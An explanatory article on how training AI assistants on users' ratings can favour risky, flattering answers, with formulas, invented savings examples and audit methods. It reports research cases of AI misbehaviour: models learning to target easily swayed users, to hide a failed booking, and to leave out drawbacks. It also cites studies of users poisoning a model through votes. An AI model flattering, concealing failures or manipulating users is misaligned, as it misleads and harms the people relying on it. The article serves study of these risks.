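# Biased user feedback as a training signal: how ratings can push AI assistants toward risky answers

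## How an assistant learns from its users' ratings

AI assistants such as ChatGPT are language models that companies have trained further on people's judgements of their answers. Some of these people are paid to judge answers, and others are the assistant's own users, who press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down beneath an answer. Users rate an answer right away, often while still reading it, but the harm from bad advice may come months later, or nobody may ever trace it to the advice. Training an assistant to get higher ratings can therefore push it toward answers that please users at first but harm them later.

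Suppose a user has six months of living costs in a savings account and asks whether to move the money into a share that has risen 40% since the spring. A risky answer would agree, saying that the company is doing well and savings accounts pay little interest, and explain how to place the order. Risky answers please the user or bring an immediate benefit, but carry a larger chance of later harm. A careful answer would explain that the savings are there in case the user loses their salary, that the share may be down by a third just then, and that any bet should come out of money the user can spare. Careful answers warn, hedge, correct or decline, and serve the user better over time.

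The user rates the answer within a minute or so, before the share has fallen. They asked because they did not know, so they are poorly placed to judge whether a warning is sound or overcautious, and if they hoped for a yes, they have just got one. Ratings are rarely corrected later, because a user who loses the money seldom returns to an old conversation to change a rating, and a user who heeds the warning may never notice the loss they avoided. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists this short-sightedness among several sources of faulty ratings, along with a taste for validation and the user's limited view of what the assistant did. This does not prove that users prefer the risky answer, since many people value a blunt warning about their savings, so a developer has to measure which answer gets better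 ratings.

### Post-training, step by step

A language model first learns to predict what comes next in a vast body of text. Its developer then shapes it into an assistant through stages called post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the order of these stages for ChatGPT. The model first learns to imitate a broad set of ideal answers written by people or existing models. Reinforcement learning follows. The model writes answers to a request, one or more reward signals (scores that training tries to raise) grade them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring answers less likely. The model is not shown a correct answer at this stage.

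OpenAI combines many training signals, covering whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The relative weights affect how the assistant behaves, and even a small weight on users' liking can decide between answers that the other signals score equally. For instance, every statement in the risky answer about the share may be true, so a check on factual accuracy might score both answers the same, leaving users' ratings to decide between them. In April 2025, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a signal in an update to its GPT-4o model. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become too eager to please. Developers now also generate much training data from written specifications, but Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) write in *Who's in Charge?* that human feedback still plays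 a central role and that most of it captures short-term preferences.

Reinforcement learning can also go too far. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, describes models that repeat themselves, switch languages or fill their answers with odd characters because training pushed too hard on a score. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, usually the one that came out of the example-answer stage. Training then tries to maximise

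average reward − (1/β) × KL(new model ‖ starting model).

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. Each answer the new model writes has a ratio, which is the probability the new model gives that answer divided by the probability the starting model gave it. KL is the average of the logarithms of these ratios, and it is zero when the two models behave identically. β is the optimisation pressure, or how far training moves the model toward high-scoring answers, and a larger β means stronger pressure. Much of the literature, including Lambert's book, instead uses β for the weight on the penalty, so a large β there means weak pressure.

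An invented example shows how the penalty limits changes from the starting model. Suppose the starting model gives the risky answer to the savings question 10% of the time, and that 80% of users would approve of the risky answer and 60% of the careful one. The reward gap, which is the average score of risky answers minus that of careful ones, is then 0.2. Raising the share of risky answers from 10% to 50% adds 0.08 to the average reward and produces a KL of 0.51. The penalty for this change is 0.10 when β is 5, which is more than the added reward, but only 0.03 when β is 20. If the starting model gave the risky answer only 1% of the time, reaching 50% would produce a KL of 1.61, about three times as much.

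The penalty works well against gibberish because it is large for text that the starting model almost never writes. But it is small for fluent bad advice that the model already gives now and then, and the formula has no term for harm that would raise it.

### Paid annotators and users

Annotator feedback comes from people a developer pays to compare or grade answers using written guidelines. It differs from user feedback in ways that matter for the savings question.

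| | Annotator feedback | User feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Who rates | Paid workers, often through a data vendor | Any user who chooses to react |
| What they know | The guidelines and often a rival answer, but little about the asker's life | Their own situation and what they meant, but often not whether the answer is right |
| When they rate | While grading, before any consequences | During or just after the conversation, before most consequences |
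| What the model can learn about the rater | Little, unless the annotator also wrote the request | Whatever the user reveals: opinions, mood, how easily they are swayed |

Annotators, like users, rate financial advice without seeing what happens to the savings. But annotators have no hopes of their own that depend on the answer, and they work from a guideline, which can require them to mark down an answer that recommends putting an emergency fund into one share.

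The last row matters more than it may seem, because users give evidence during the conversation of the kind of answer they will reward, and the model can fit its answer to that evidence before they rate it. Williams and colleagues trained models on simulated users of whom only 2% were gameable, meaning that they would rate a harmful answer well if the model handled them the right way. The models learned to pick out those users and behaved properly with the rest. Annotators who write their own requests also reveal something about what they will reward. Lambert reports that it is an open question whether the person who writes a request should also judge the answers, and credits the question to the researcher John Schulman. Separating the two roles would guard against flattery, but it makes long conversations impractical to collect, since somebody has to reply to each answer.

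### Why developers want user feedback

Developers train on users' ratings partly because they are free. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract for annotators' comparisons costs about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over about six weeks, and that much of the data in the early batches has to be thrown away. Users also rate answers from the current model, and Lambert stresses that judgements of a model's own recent answers are more useful for training it than judgements of another model's. Williams and colleagues add that user feedback is commercially attractive because satisfied users come back and individual reactions allow an assistant to adapt to each person.

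*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a 2025 paper from Meta by Han, Chen and colleagues, also makes an argument of principle, that annotators following a guideline express preferences the researchers defined, while the people who use the assistant have other goals and values. This seems right but incomplete. A guideline may reward thoroughness where users want two lines, but it may also contain the only instruction in the process to protect the user's savings.

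Users can also see faults that models miss. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) collected complaints that users had typed into real conversations and had models revise the faulty answers with and without the complaint. A larger model resolved 89% of the issues with the complaint and 70% without it, while a small model resolved 53% and 26%. In cases where only the revision informed by the complaint had solved the problem, a strong AI judge was asked to choose between the two revisions. It chose the correct one 34% of the time for the larger model's revisions and 54% for the small model's, so a developer who replaced users with an automated judge would lose some of what users know.

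On real conversations, though, "resolved" meant that another model judged the revision to have done what the user asked, and its verdicts agreed only weakly with those of human checkers (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A revision that gave in to a mistaken user could therefore pass. The evidence is firmer for answers in which the researchers had planted known errors, where the kappa was 0.81. On those answers, simulated feedback raised the repair rate from 86% to 96% for the larger model and from 43% to 78% for the small one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that only about half of the real complaints applied to everyone who might ask the same question. Much of the rest was personal taste, such as a request that a pasta recipe be vegan. Typed complaints also carry far more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

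### From ratings to a changed model

Developers can use ratings to train a reward model, a second model that predicts the score people would give an answer. Reinforcement learning produces far more answers than people could grade, so the reward model scores them instead. The most common kind, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, learns from comparisons. It gives each answer a number, and the difference between two numbers sets the predicted chance that a person prefers one answer to the other. Equal numbers mean a 50% chance, and a lead of 1 means about 73%. Thumbs data rarely contain comparisons, because a user normally sees only one answer. A developer can instead train the reward model to predict the probability of a good reaction, as Han and colleagues did with the heart symbols that users left on answers. If users tend to like encouragement about money, such a model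 will score an encouraging answer highly even for a user who has not rated anything. Han and colleagues noticed a bias of this sort in their reward model, which sometimes gave lower scores to refusals that were entirely proper.

A reward model can also be used for best-of-N selection, in which the assistant drafts N answers to a request and the user sees the one the reward model scores highest. Lambert points out that this leaves the assistant itself unchanged. It still affects what users read, and a larger N increases the optimisation pressure towards answers that the reward model scores highly. If the assistant writes the risky answer 10% of the time and the reward model always ranks it first, the user sees it with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, when there are four drafts, and 81% when there are sixteen.

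To make the change permanent, a developer can train the model on the highest-scoring drafts, a method called rejection sampling. Han and colleagues used a repeated version with four drafts per request and a drift penalty. The developer can select the best draft for each request, which keeps every request in the training set, or the best drafts overall, which can leave some requests out. In Lambert's example of the second approach, with five requests and four drafts each, one request contributes two answers and another contributes none. If the scores come from user feedback, the requests left out would presumably include many that call for unwelcome news.

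Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or KTO, does without a separate reward model. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, built it for data in which each answer carries a single label, good or bad, with no rival answer for comparison. The name refers to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. For each labelled answer, KTO computes r, the logarithm of the answer's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the starting model. It then compares r with a reference point z, an estimate of the model's overall drift, and assigns a value:

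good answer: w₁ × σ(k(r − z))
bad answer: w₂ × σ(k(z − r)).

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, k sets its steepness, and w₁ and w₂ are weights for the two labels. Training raises the total value. This requires the model to learn what distinguishes good answers from bad ones, because making every answer more probable would raise z along with r.

Because the curve flattens at both ends, an answer whose label strongly conflicts with the model's current behaviour has almost no influence. This limits the damage from stray mislabelled examples, but it can also cause training to ignore hard examples that matter, and it does not protect against a bias that most raters share. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that when labels conflict and the two weights are equal, the KTO update favours the answer that the majority prefers. If most users approve of the gamble, KTO will move the model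 toward it. They suggest a heavier weight on bad answers for tasks where avoiding harm matters most, but that helps only if somebody has labelled the harmful answers bad.

In experiments on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat Direct Preference Optimization, a standard method that requires pairs. In one test, KTO used only a single answer per request, which cut the data by 72%. The KTO model's answers beat reference answers 63% of the time, against 60% for the method with the full pairs. The margins of error overlap, so the result is best treated as a tie, which is still impressive with so much less data. The results show that training can work without pairs. However, most of the labels came from splitting existing comparisons into a good answer and a bad one, so the results are weak evidence of what a model would learn from live users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

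### Sycophancy and other ways to win a rating

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or sound judgement. An assistant is sycophantic if it praises a weak business plan, or if it drops a correct answer because the user objected. Sycophancy is a behaviour of the assistant, whereas biased user feedback is a fault in the signal that trains it, and either can occur without the other. Annotators, like users, can reward agreeable answers. Lambert notes that this tendency reflects human habits that annotators' instructions often don't cover.

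Flattery is one form of feedback gaming, which covers any means of obtaining good ratings that does not serve the user. In one of the simulations by Williams and colleagues, a booking tool failed where the user could not see it, and the trained assistant learned to report that the booking had gone through. This was concealment rather than flattery, since the user had no opinion for the assistant to agree with. In another, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks so that more of them would go ahead. In the savings question, a user with no view about the share may still enjoy being told that it is a fine opportunity. A test that counts only how often an assistant gives in to stated opinions would not detect a problem with that answer.

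## Checking which answers the ratings favour

A developer can check which answers users' ratings favour before training on them. Averaging the ratings is not enough, because they depart from users' interests for several reasons. Some of these reasons favour risky answers, while others only hide what users think.

### Ratings given before the consequences

This example returns to the savings question with new invented numbers. Some users get the risky answer and others get the careful one. A month later the share's price has fallen, and the developer asks everyone who approved of their answer whether they still do.

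| | Risky answer | Careful answer | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who approve at once | 75% | 60% | +0.15 |
| Approvers who withdraw approval within a month | 40% | 5% | |
| Users who still approve after a month | 45% | 57% | −0.12 |

The last row gives the proportion of users who approved at first and still approve in hindsight, which is 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45 for the risky answer and 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57 for the careful one. Immediate ratings favour the risky answer, while hindsight ratings, which users give once they know the consequences, favour the careful one. If 57% still approve of the careful answer, this reversal requires more than 24% of the risky answer's early approvers to change their minds. If the share price had kept rising, few of them would have done so, and the hindsight ratings would also have favoured the risky answer, although the advice was just as poor. The table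 leaves out users who resented the warning at first but were later glad of it, and counting them would help the careful answer.

Delay matters only if people act on what the assistant tells them, and many seem to. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations.

The closest data to hindsight ratings from a real product come from Anthropic's study of its assistant, Claude. Sharma and colleagues sampled more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They looked for three kinds of what they call disempowerment potential: the conversation could leave the user with false beliefs, or the user was handing over moral judgements or personal decisions to the assistant. For each kind, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger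 share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. The pattern held in every topic area, so it does not arise merely because people rate relationship advice more warmly than computer code.

The researchers then picked out conversations with signs that the harm had already happened. Where users had acted against their own values or adopted a moral judgement that was not theirs, often expressing regret, the share of thumbs-up was well below average. Where users had come to believe something false, it was above average. One would expect this if users tend to like harmful answers unless they notice the harm. But the low ratings partly reflect how the conversations were chosen, since regret was one of the signs the researchers used to identify harm, and a user who regrets following advice is unlikely to praise it.

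The study also can't show that users would have rated a more restrained answer lower, because each user saw only the conversation they had. A language model did the classifying, and more than 95% of its labels fell within one step of a human's on a four-step scale, which is a lenient check. The finding still matters because it comes from the kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that a company might train on.

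### A liking for agreement

A user who has half decided to buy the share will probably enjoy hearing that it is a good idea, even if the price never moves. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), whose first author also led the Anthropic study above, reported early evidence of this preference. Annotators comparing answers were more likely to choose one that matched the user's views, and people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

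Much stronger evidence now comes from people discussing their own lives. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 2,405 participants in the United States, on how advice that takes the user's side affects the user and their opinion of the assistant. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people each recalled a real conflict with someone and discussed it with an AI over eight rounds. The model affirmed the actions of half the participants and disapproved of the other half's.

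Participants who received affirmation rated the answers about half a point higher in quality on a seven-point scale. They also trusted the model more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Yet they were 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The other two experiments used imagined dilemmas in which an online community had judged the person to be in the wrong. Participants' judgements shifted more in these experiments, and they showed a similar preference for the affirming answer. Across the three experiments, participants rated the affirming answers roughly 9 to 15% higher in quality.

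Using a cooler tone or labelling the advice as AI-generated did not weaken the effect on people's judgement. Participants often described the affirming model as objective or fair, which suggests that many did not think they were rewarding flattery. Developers therefore can't expect users to correct for flattery when they rate answers.

Cheng and colleagues also measured how often 11 leading models gave such answers. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, and they sided with the poster in 51% of the disputes where the online community had judged against the poster. These results fit the idea that training on approval produces agreement, but they don't establish it, since the models had been through many kinds of training.

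The experiments probably overstate how much users would mark down a good careful answer. They compared affirmation with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. A careful answer about savings can take seriously the user's wish to earn more and still advise against the plan, without disapproving of anybody, but no participant rated an answer like that. Participants also gave their ratings right after the conversation, so the experiments don't show whether those who lost a friend would have thought less of the advice later.

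### Errors the user cannot see

Suppose the risky answer also claims, falsely, that the share has never lost more than a tenth of its value in a year. A user who does not know the share's history will not mark the answer down for the error. The missing penalty makes the rating depend more on tone, confidence and agreement, but does not by itself favour either kind of answer.

An experiment by Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, shows how hard financial advice is to judge. Participants played an investor with a written set of needs, discussed four companies with an AI adviser and then ranked the companies as investments. The researchers compared each ranking with a financial expert's, using a correlation that is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order. The average correlation was 0.11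 with an adviser that had no information about the investor's needs and 0.31 with one that had first asked about them. The 29 participants rated the two advisers about the same on six of seven questions, including trust and overall satisfaction. They noticed a difference only in how much financial knowledge the adviser provided.

In sessions where the second adviser had misunderstood what the investor wanted, the correlation fell to −0.23, so participants' choices tended somewhat to go against the expert's. With only 29 people, the experiment could have missed a modest difference in the ratings. People also judge answers better on more familiar topics. In an experiment on general-knowledge questions, described below, participants rated false answers clearly less accurate than true ones. The bias from errors that raters don't notice therefore probably varies a good deal by topic.

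### Users who steer the ratings

Some users rate answers for reasons unrelated to quality. Someone who owns a company's shares could approve every answer that recommends them, hoping the assistant will then recommend them to others. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM Hypnosis* that a single ordinary user's votes can change a model for everyone who uses it, and can even plant false financial news in it.

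Users can steer a model without planning to. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reproduces a real conversation in which a user got a model to break its safety rules and then responded with approval. That user may not have been thinking about training, but the approval would enter the data as a good rating for a harmful answer. Averaging many ratings gives some protection against one such user, but less on rare topics, which may have only a few ratings.

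### Who rates, who stays silent and who leaves

Most users never give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and those who do are not a random sample. In a survey of ChatGPT users, *Constraining Participation* (2024) found that frequent users, especially daily ones, were more likely to give this feedback. They may well be users who already like how the assistant behaves. Users who want to help do not always give informative ratings, either. The interviews in *Feedback by Design* (2026) identified barriers that kept even experienced users at technology companies and universities from giving high-quality feedback.

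Users who don't leave a rating can distort the approval rate in either direction. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 users get the careful answer about their savings, and that 600 approve and 400 do not. If one in twenty of each group rates it, the developer sees 30 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down, which correctly gives 60% approval. If annoyance makes the second group twice as likely to rate, there are 40 thumbs-down and approval appears to be 43%. If annoyed users instead tend to close the window, making them half as likely to rate, there are 10 thumbs-down and approval appears to be 75%. In the last case the ratings would understate the users' displeasure, but a developer might detect it by also tracking how many users came back.

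Researchers can measure whether refusals make users leave. A model asked nearly the same thing twice may refuse once and comply once, partly by chance. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used this variation to compare what users did next in public logs covering 15 models, adjusting for the request's content and sensitivity. Thirteen combinations of a model and a group of users had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message, and in the other six there was no clear effect.

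For one older model, Koala-13b, users were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer, but the adjustment reduced the estimated effect of the refusal itself to 3 points, because people who make sensitive requests tend to leave early whatever the assistant replies. Staying isn't a sign of satisfaction either. In the one group where refusals seemed to keep people talking, 78% of the messages they typed after a refusal repeated or escalated the refused request. Kireyev also warns that the logs come from research platforms popular with enthusiasts and testers, so the effects may differ in size on a consumer product.

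### Refusals and expressed doubt

Researchers have studied refusals and hedges more than other parts of careful behaviour. The evidence on refusals mostly shows that users dislike them. Kireyev cites an analysis by Pasch (2025) of about 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors choose between answers from two models. Answers that refused on ethical grounds won 8% of their contests, against 36% for ordinary answers. Pasch did not adjust for differences between the requests that lead to refusals and other requests, so those differences may explain some of the gap.

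*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that avoids that problem. The researchers showed 599 people 18 questions each, on subjects such as health, law and finance, with answers that were either true or false. Most participants also saw some refusals. The researchers rotated the answers so that different people saw different kinds of answer to the same question. On a five-point scale, participants were most satisfied with true answers, about 0.75 points less satisfied with false ones, and least satisfied with refusals. They also rated the false answers about 0.8 points less accurate than the true ones. So they could often tell that something was wrong with a false answer, but still preferred it to a refusal.

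Giving a short reason for a refusal, such as a lack of relevant information, made participants more satisfied with it when refusals were rare. With two refusals in 18 questions, satisfaction rose from 1.23 to 1.91. With four refusals, it rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be chance. Participants did not rate the system's other answers as more accurate because it refused some questions. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) also found that people thought better of refusals that came with an explanation, but still preferred an assistant that complied.

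Nahar and colleagues' experiment is limited evidence about the savings question. Its participants had nothing at stake, and every question had a true answer, so a refusal withheld something useful. A careful answer about savings still gives the user plenty to work with. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) also provides some contrary evidence. It searched a set of human comparisons for features that separate winning answers from losing ones, and found that refusal was not a strong factor. Longer answers and a more positive tone had slight advantages. How much people penalise a refusal evidently depends on who they are and what they asked for.

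*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined the datasets behind earlier reward models and found that human raters were also biased against answers that expressed uncertainty. But they chose plain statements slightly more often than ones with added expressions of confidence. Reward models trained on such judgements have a similar bias. Those tested in *One Bias After Another* (2026) scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. When the correct answer contained a hedge, their accuracy in picking it fell by an average of 22.6%. An answer that says the share "may" fall could therefore score lower because of the word "may", even though that word makes the answer true.

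People use hedges, even if they rate hedged answers lower. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), participants decided whether to accept statements from an AI partner. When the researchers placed hedges only on the wrong statements, acceptance of those statements fell from 59% to 34%, and acceptance of correct ones barely changed. When the AI chose where to hedge, about three in ten of its hedges were on correct statements, and acceptance of those fell from 87% to 49%. The numbers in the second condition are small, and the overall differences were not statistically significant. Still, the results suggest that some dislike of hedging is reasonable. If an assistant hedges everything, users can't tell a serious warning from a routine one, and a low rating may be a fair response.

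### Evidence about risk itself

Most of this evidence concerns agreement, refusal or tone, which are different from risk. The risky answer about savings is also the agreeable one, but only because the user hoped for a yes. If a nervous user asked whether it would be foolish to buy the share, the careful answer would be the agreeable one, and a preference for agreement would favour caution. Few studies have directly tested whether ratings favour risk itself.

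The second experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues comes closest. Another 31 participants used two financial advisers that ran on the same model but had different personalities. The extroverted adviser used more positive language and, according to the researchers' reading of the conversations, emphasised an investment's attractions and passed over serious drawbacks. The conscientious adviser used more negative and uncertain language and gave a more balanced view. Participants' rankings matched the expert's less closely after they talked to the extroverted adviser (a correlation of 0.12, versus 0.26 for the conscientious one), yet they were more willing to use it again (5.46 versus 4.89 on a seven-point scale, p = 0.005).

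This looks much like a preference for the risky answer, but the result is fragile. The paper's abstract also mentions higher satisfaction, but the extroverted adviser's lead on that question, the one most like a thumbs-up, was well within the range of chance (5.58 against 5.27). The researchers also did not show that the difference in the quality of guidance was more than chance. The participants were playing a part and had no money to lose, and the "correct" ranking measured how well each company suited the investor, not how the investment turned out. The advisers ran on a small, outdated model, though this matters less for a question about what people like. The experiment gives developers a reason to look for a bias toward risk, but it provides no estimate of its size.

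*Feedback Forensics* (2025), a toolkit for measuring which traits a set of ratings rewards, found that general votes from arena websites did not favour answers that were less harmful or that raised ethical considerations, whereas two other sets of human judgements did. Failing to reward caution is weaker than rewarding risk, but it means that other traits users like, such as confidence, could decide which answer wins.

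A reward model also may not pick up all of the bias in the ratings. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial requests that invited disempowering answers, such as a request to be told what to do, and drew 32 answers to each from a Claude model. They then selected among the answers using one of Anthropic's standard reward models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Stronger selection did not change the share of disempowering answers much. The reward model's scores therefore did not show the preference for disempowering answers that the thumbs data suggested, but they did not reliably filter out such answers either. The comparison is loose, since the thumbs came from real conversations and the reward model's scores from artificial ones.

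### An audit before training

Published evidence can't establish the size, or even the direction, of the reward gap for a particular product, so the developer has to measure it there. The audit begins with a sample of requests that could plausibly receive either a risky or a careful answer. The sample should include extra requests about money, health and relationships rather than be drawn at random from traffic. In Sharma and colleagues' study, about 40% of Claude conversations concerned software, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with about 8% for relationships and lifestyle and 5% for health. The sample should also include requests where boldness is right, such as a user with ample savings asking about investing a small part of them, so that the audit doesn't count every cautious answer as a good one.

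For each request, the developer needs two answers that give different advice but are otherwise as similar as possible. If the risky answer is short and cheerful and the careful one is long and stern, the audit will measure tone and length. A second careful version, which acknowledges what the user hopes for before advising against it, would show how much of the gap in ratings comes from the advice and how much from its delivery.

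Users then see one answer or the other at random and rate it. Giving real savers bad advice to test their reactions would be wrong, so for high-stakes requests the raters should be volunteers who know that they are judging examples. This makes the test less realistic, because volunteers have no savings at risk and may care less about the answer. Existing logs can partly make up for this. Kireyev's method relies on chance differences between a model's answers to nearly identical requests, and labelling costs about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations. He thinks it could be applied to hedging or length as well as refusal. The method fails where the model nearly always behaves the same way. One model in his study refused 68% of sensitive requests, which left too few answered ones for comparison.

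This check needs a large sample. With 400 ratings of each answer, a measured gap of 0.15 has a margin of error of about 0.06 either way. With 100 ratings of each, the margin is about 0.13, barely small enough to show that the gap is not zero. If one user in twenty leaves a rating, 8,000 users must see each answer to produce 400 ratings of it, and the developer needs that many again for every topic it wants to measure separately.

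Experts in the subject should judge the same answers without knowing how users rated them. They should decide which answer was better given what anyone could have known at the time, so that a bad recommendation does not count as good because the share happened to rise. Where users and experts disagree, somebody should read the cases, because experts can be too cautious and users may have had a good reason for their choice. Users should also be asked again later, when they know what happened, which the experts do not. A follow-up after a month will miss many people, perhaps including those who lost the most. To check whether the conclusion depends on these missing users, the developer can calculate the later gap twice, first assuming that all those who originally approved still do, and then that none do.

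The results then need to be split by topic and by type of user, because an average can hide the group that matters most. In an invented example, nine users in ten slightly prefer careful answers (a gap of −0.05) and the tenth strongly prefers risky ones (a gap of +0.30). The overall gap is −0.015, so the ratings look harmless. But a model that can tell the two groups apart would be rewarded for giving risky answers to the second group, which is how Williams and colleagues' models came to target 2% of users.

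Useful ways to group the ratings include how well users know the subject, how often they use the assistant and which way they were leaning before they asked. Grouping by prior leaning helps to separate a preference for risk from a preference for agreement. If users who feared the investment also rate the risky answer higher, agreement can't explain their ratings. Conversations that show signs of distress or dependence are worth grouping separately, since Sharma and colleagues found disempowerment potential more often in them.

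An audit also goes out of date. Kireyev found that refusals by the same version of GPT-4o reduced further messages by 7.6 points among general users and by 2.9 points in a group selected for sensitive requests. He recommends repeating the measurement regularly, for example quarterly, because a product's users and their requests change even when the model does not.

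## Predicting what training on the ratings will do

A developer who has measured the reward gap can use a short formula to predict roughly how far training will move the model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use it to work out when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model more sycophantic. Their main results hold for any behaviour that is either present in an answer or absent, so they also apply to risky advice.

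### From a reward gap to a share of answers

Training with a drift penalty tries to maximise the average reward minus 1/β times the KL divergence from the starting model. At the best compromise between the two, the model can't gain anything by moving a little probability from one answer to another. This means that the quantity

reward − (1/β) × log(new probability ÷ starting probability)

must be the same for every answer to a given request. If it were higher for one answer, the model would do better by giving that answer more often. Solving for the new probability gives

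new probability = starting probability × exp(β × reward) ÷ Z,

where exp is the exponential function and Z is the average of exp(β × reward) over the starting model's answers, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies each answer's probability by exp(β × reward) and then rescales. If there are only two answers, Z cancels out:

new odds of the risky answer = starting odds × exp(β × reward gap).

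In the savings example, the invented immediate ratings had a gap of +0.15 and the hindsight ratings a gap of −0.12. Suppose that β is 10 and that the starting model gives the risky answer 20% of the time (odds of 0.25). With the immediate ratings, each round of training multiplies the odds by exp(1.5), or 4.48. After one round, the odds are 1.12, so the model gives the risky answer 53% of the time. With the hindsight ratings, each round multiplies the odds by 0.30.

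| Starting share of risky answers | Reward gap | After one round | After two rounds | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +0.15 | 53% | 83% | 96% |
| 20% | −0.12 | 7% | 2% | 0.7% |
| 1% | +0.15 | 4% | 17% | 48% |
| 0.1% | +0.15 | 0.4% | 2% | 8% |

The table's figures apply if the gap stays constant and each round starts from the previous round's model, with a penalty only for drifting from that model. Three rounds at a β of 10 are then equivalent to one round at a β of 30. If the developer instead went back to the original model each time, with the same gap, the share would be 53% after every round.

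The formula also describes where training would end up if it ran to completion. It seldom does, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of change than to its size. For example, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, used a penalty so light that it corresponds to a β of 10,000, although their rewards were a reward model's scores rather than approval rates. With a β that large, the formula predicts that the model would give almost nothing but its highest-scoring answer to each request, but real training stops well before that point.

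The calculation applies to each request separately, taking into account whatever the request reveals about the user. In the earlier example, nine users in ten have a gap of −0.05 and the tenth has a gap of +0.30. If the model can tell the two groups apart, then with β at 10 and a starting share of 20%, the share of risky answers falls to 13% for the larger group and rises to 83% for the smaller one. The overall share stays at 20%, so a developer who tracked only the average would see no change.

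### When answers of the same kind get different scores

A model can word the risky answer in many ways, and users will like some versions more than others. Shapira and colleagues therefore prove a more general result, in which they weight each of the starting model's answers by exp(β × reward). The change in how often the model shows a behaviour equals the covariance between the behaviour and the weight, divided by the average weight. The covariance is positive, and the behaviour becomes more common, when answers that show it tend to have above-average weights.

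Training favors highly rated answers, whatever the reason for their ratings. If the model's risky answers are more cheerful than its careful ones, and users reward cheerfulness, training will make risky answers more common even if users don't prefer them for their risk. An audit with matched answers leaves this effect out, so to predict what training will do, the developer also needs to know the ratings gap between risky and careful answers as the model actually writes them.

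For a behaviour that is simply present or absent, the result becomes

change in share = p × (1 − p) × (M₁ − M₀) ÷ Z,

where p is the starting share of risky answers, M₁ is their average weight and M₀ is the average weight of careful answers. Dividing every weight by that of the careful answer changes nothing, so the savings example has M₁ = 4.48, M₀ = 1 and Z = 1.70. The change is 0.2 × 0.8 × 3.48 ÷ 1.70, or 0.33, which takes the share from 20% to 53% as before.

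Under weak pressure, the change is close to β × p × (1 − p) × the reward gap, so its direction depends only on which kind of answer has the higher average score. In the savings example, this approximation and the exact formula both give a rise of 1.2 percentage points at a β of 0.5. At a β of 10, the approximation gives 24 points and the exact formula gives 33.

Strong pressure makes rare, very high scores more important than averages. Suppose that 60% of users approve of every careful answer. Most risky answers have an approval rate of 55%, but one in twenty is unusually charming and has a rate of 95%. The average for risky answers is 57%, so the gap is −0.03, and a developer who compared only the averages would conclude that the ratings favour caution. If 20% of answers are risky before training, a β of 2 reduces that share slightly, to 19%. A β of 10 raises it to 36%, and a β of 20 raises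 it to 93%, because the model learns to write the charming version. The example in Shapira and colleagues' appendix shows the reverse. The averages favour the bad answers, but a few good answers score so highly that strong pressure favours good behaviour. In either case, a developer needs to score many versions of each kind of answer and look at the highest-scoring ones.

Very low scores can also make the average misleading. The usual reward model converts the chance of winning a comparison into log-odds, so a near-certain defeat counts far more than a narrow victory. Suppose nine risky answers in ten have a 60% chance of beating the careful answer, and the tenth has a 1% chance. Risky answers win 54% of comparisons, yet their average reward is about 0.09 lower than the careful answer's. Shapira and colleagues use a similar construction to show that a majority preference for agreement need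 not give it a higher average reward. But the lower average does little to stop training from favoring risky answers here. Even at a β of 1 on this scale, training multiplies the odds of a risky answer by 1.35, because the model can stop writing the risky answers that almost always lose.

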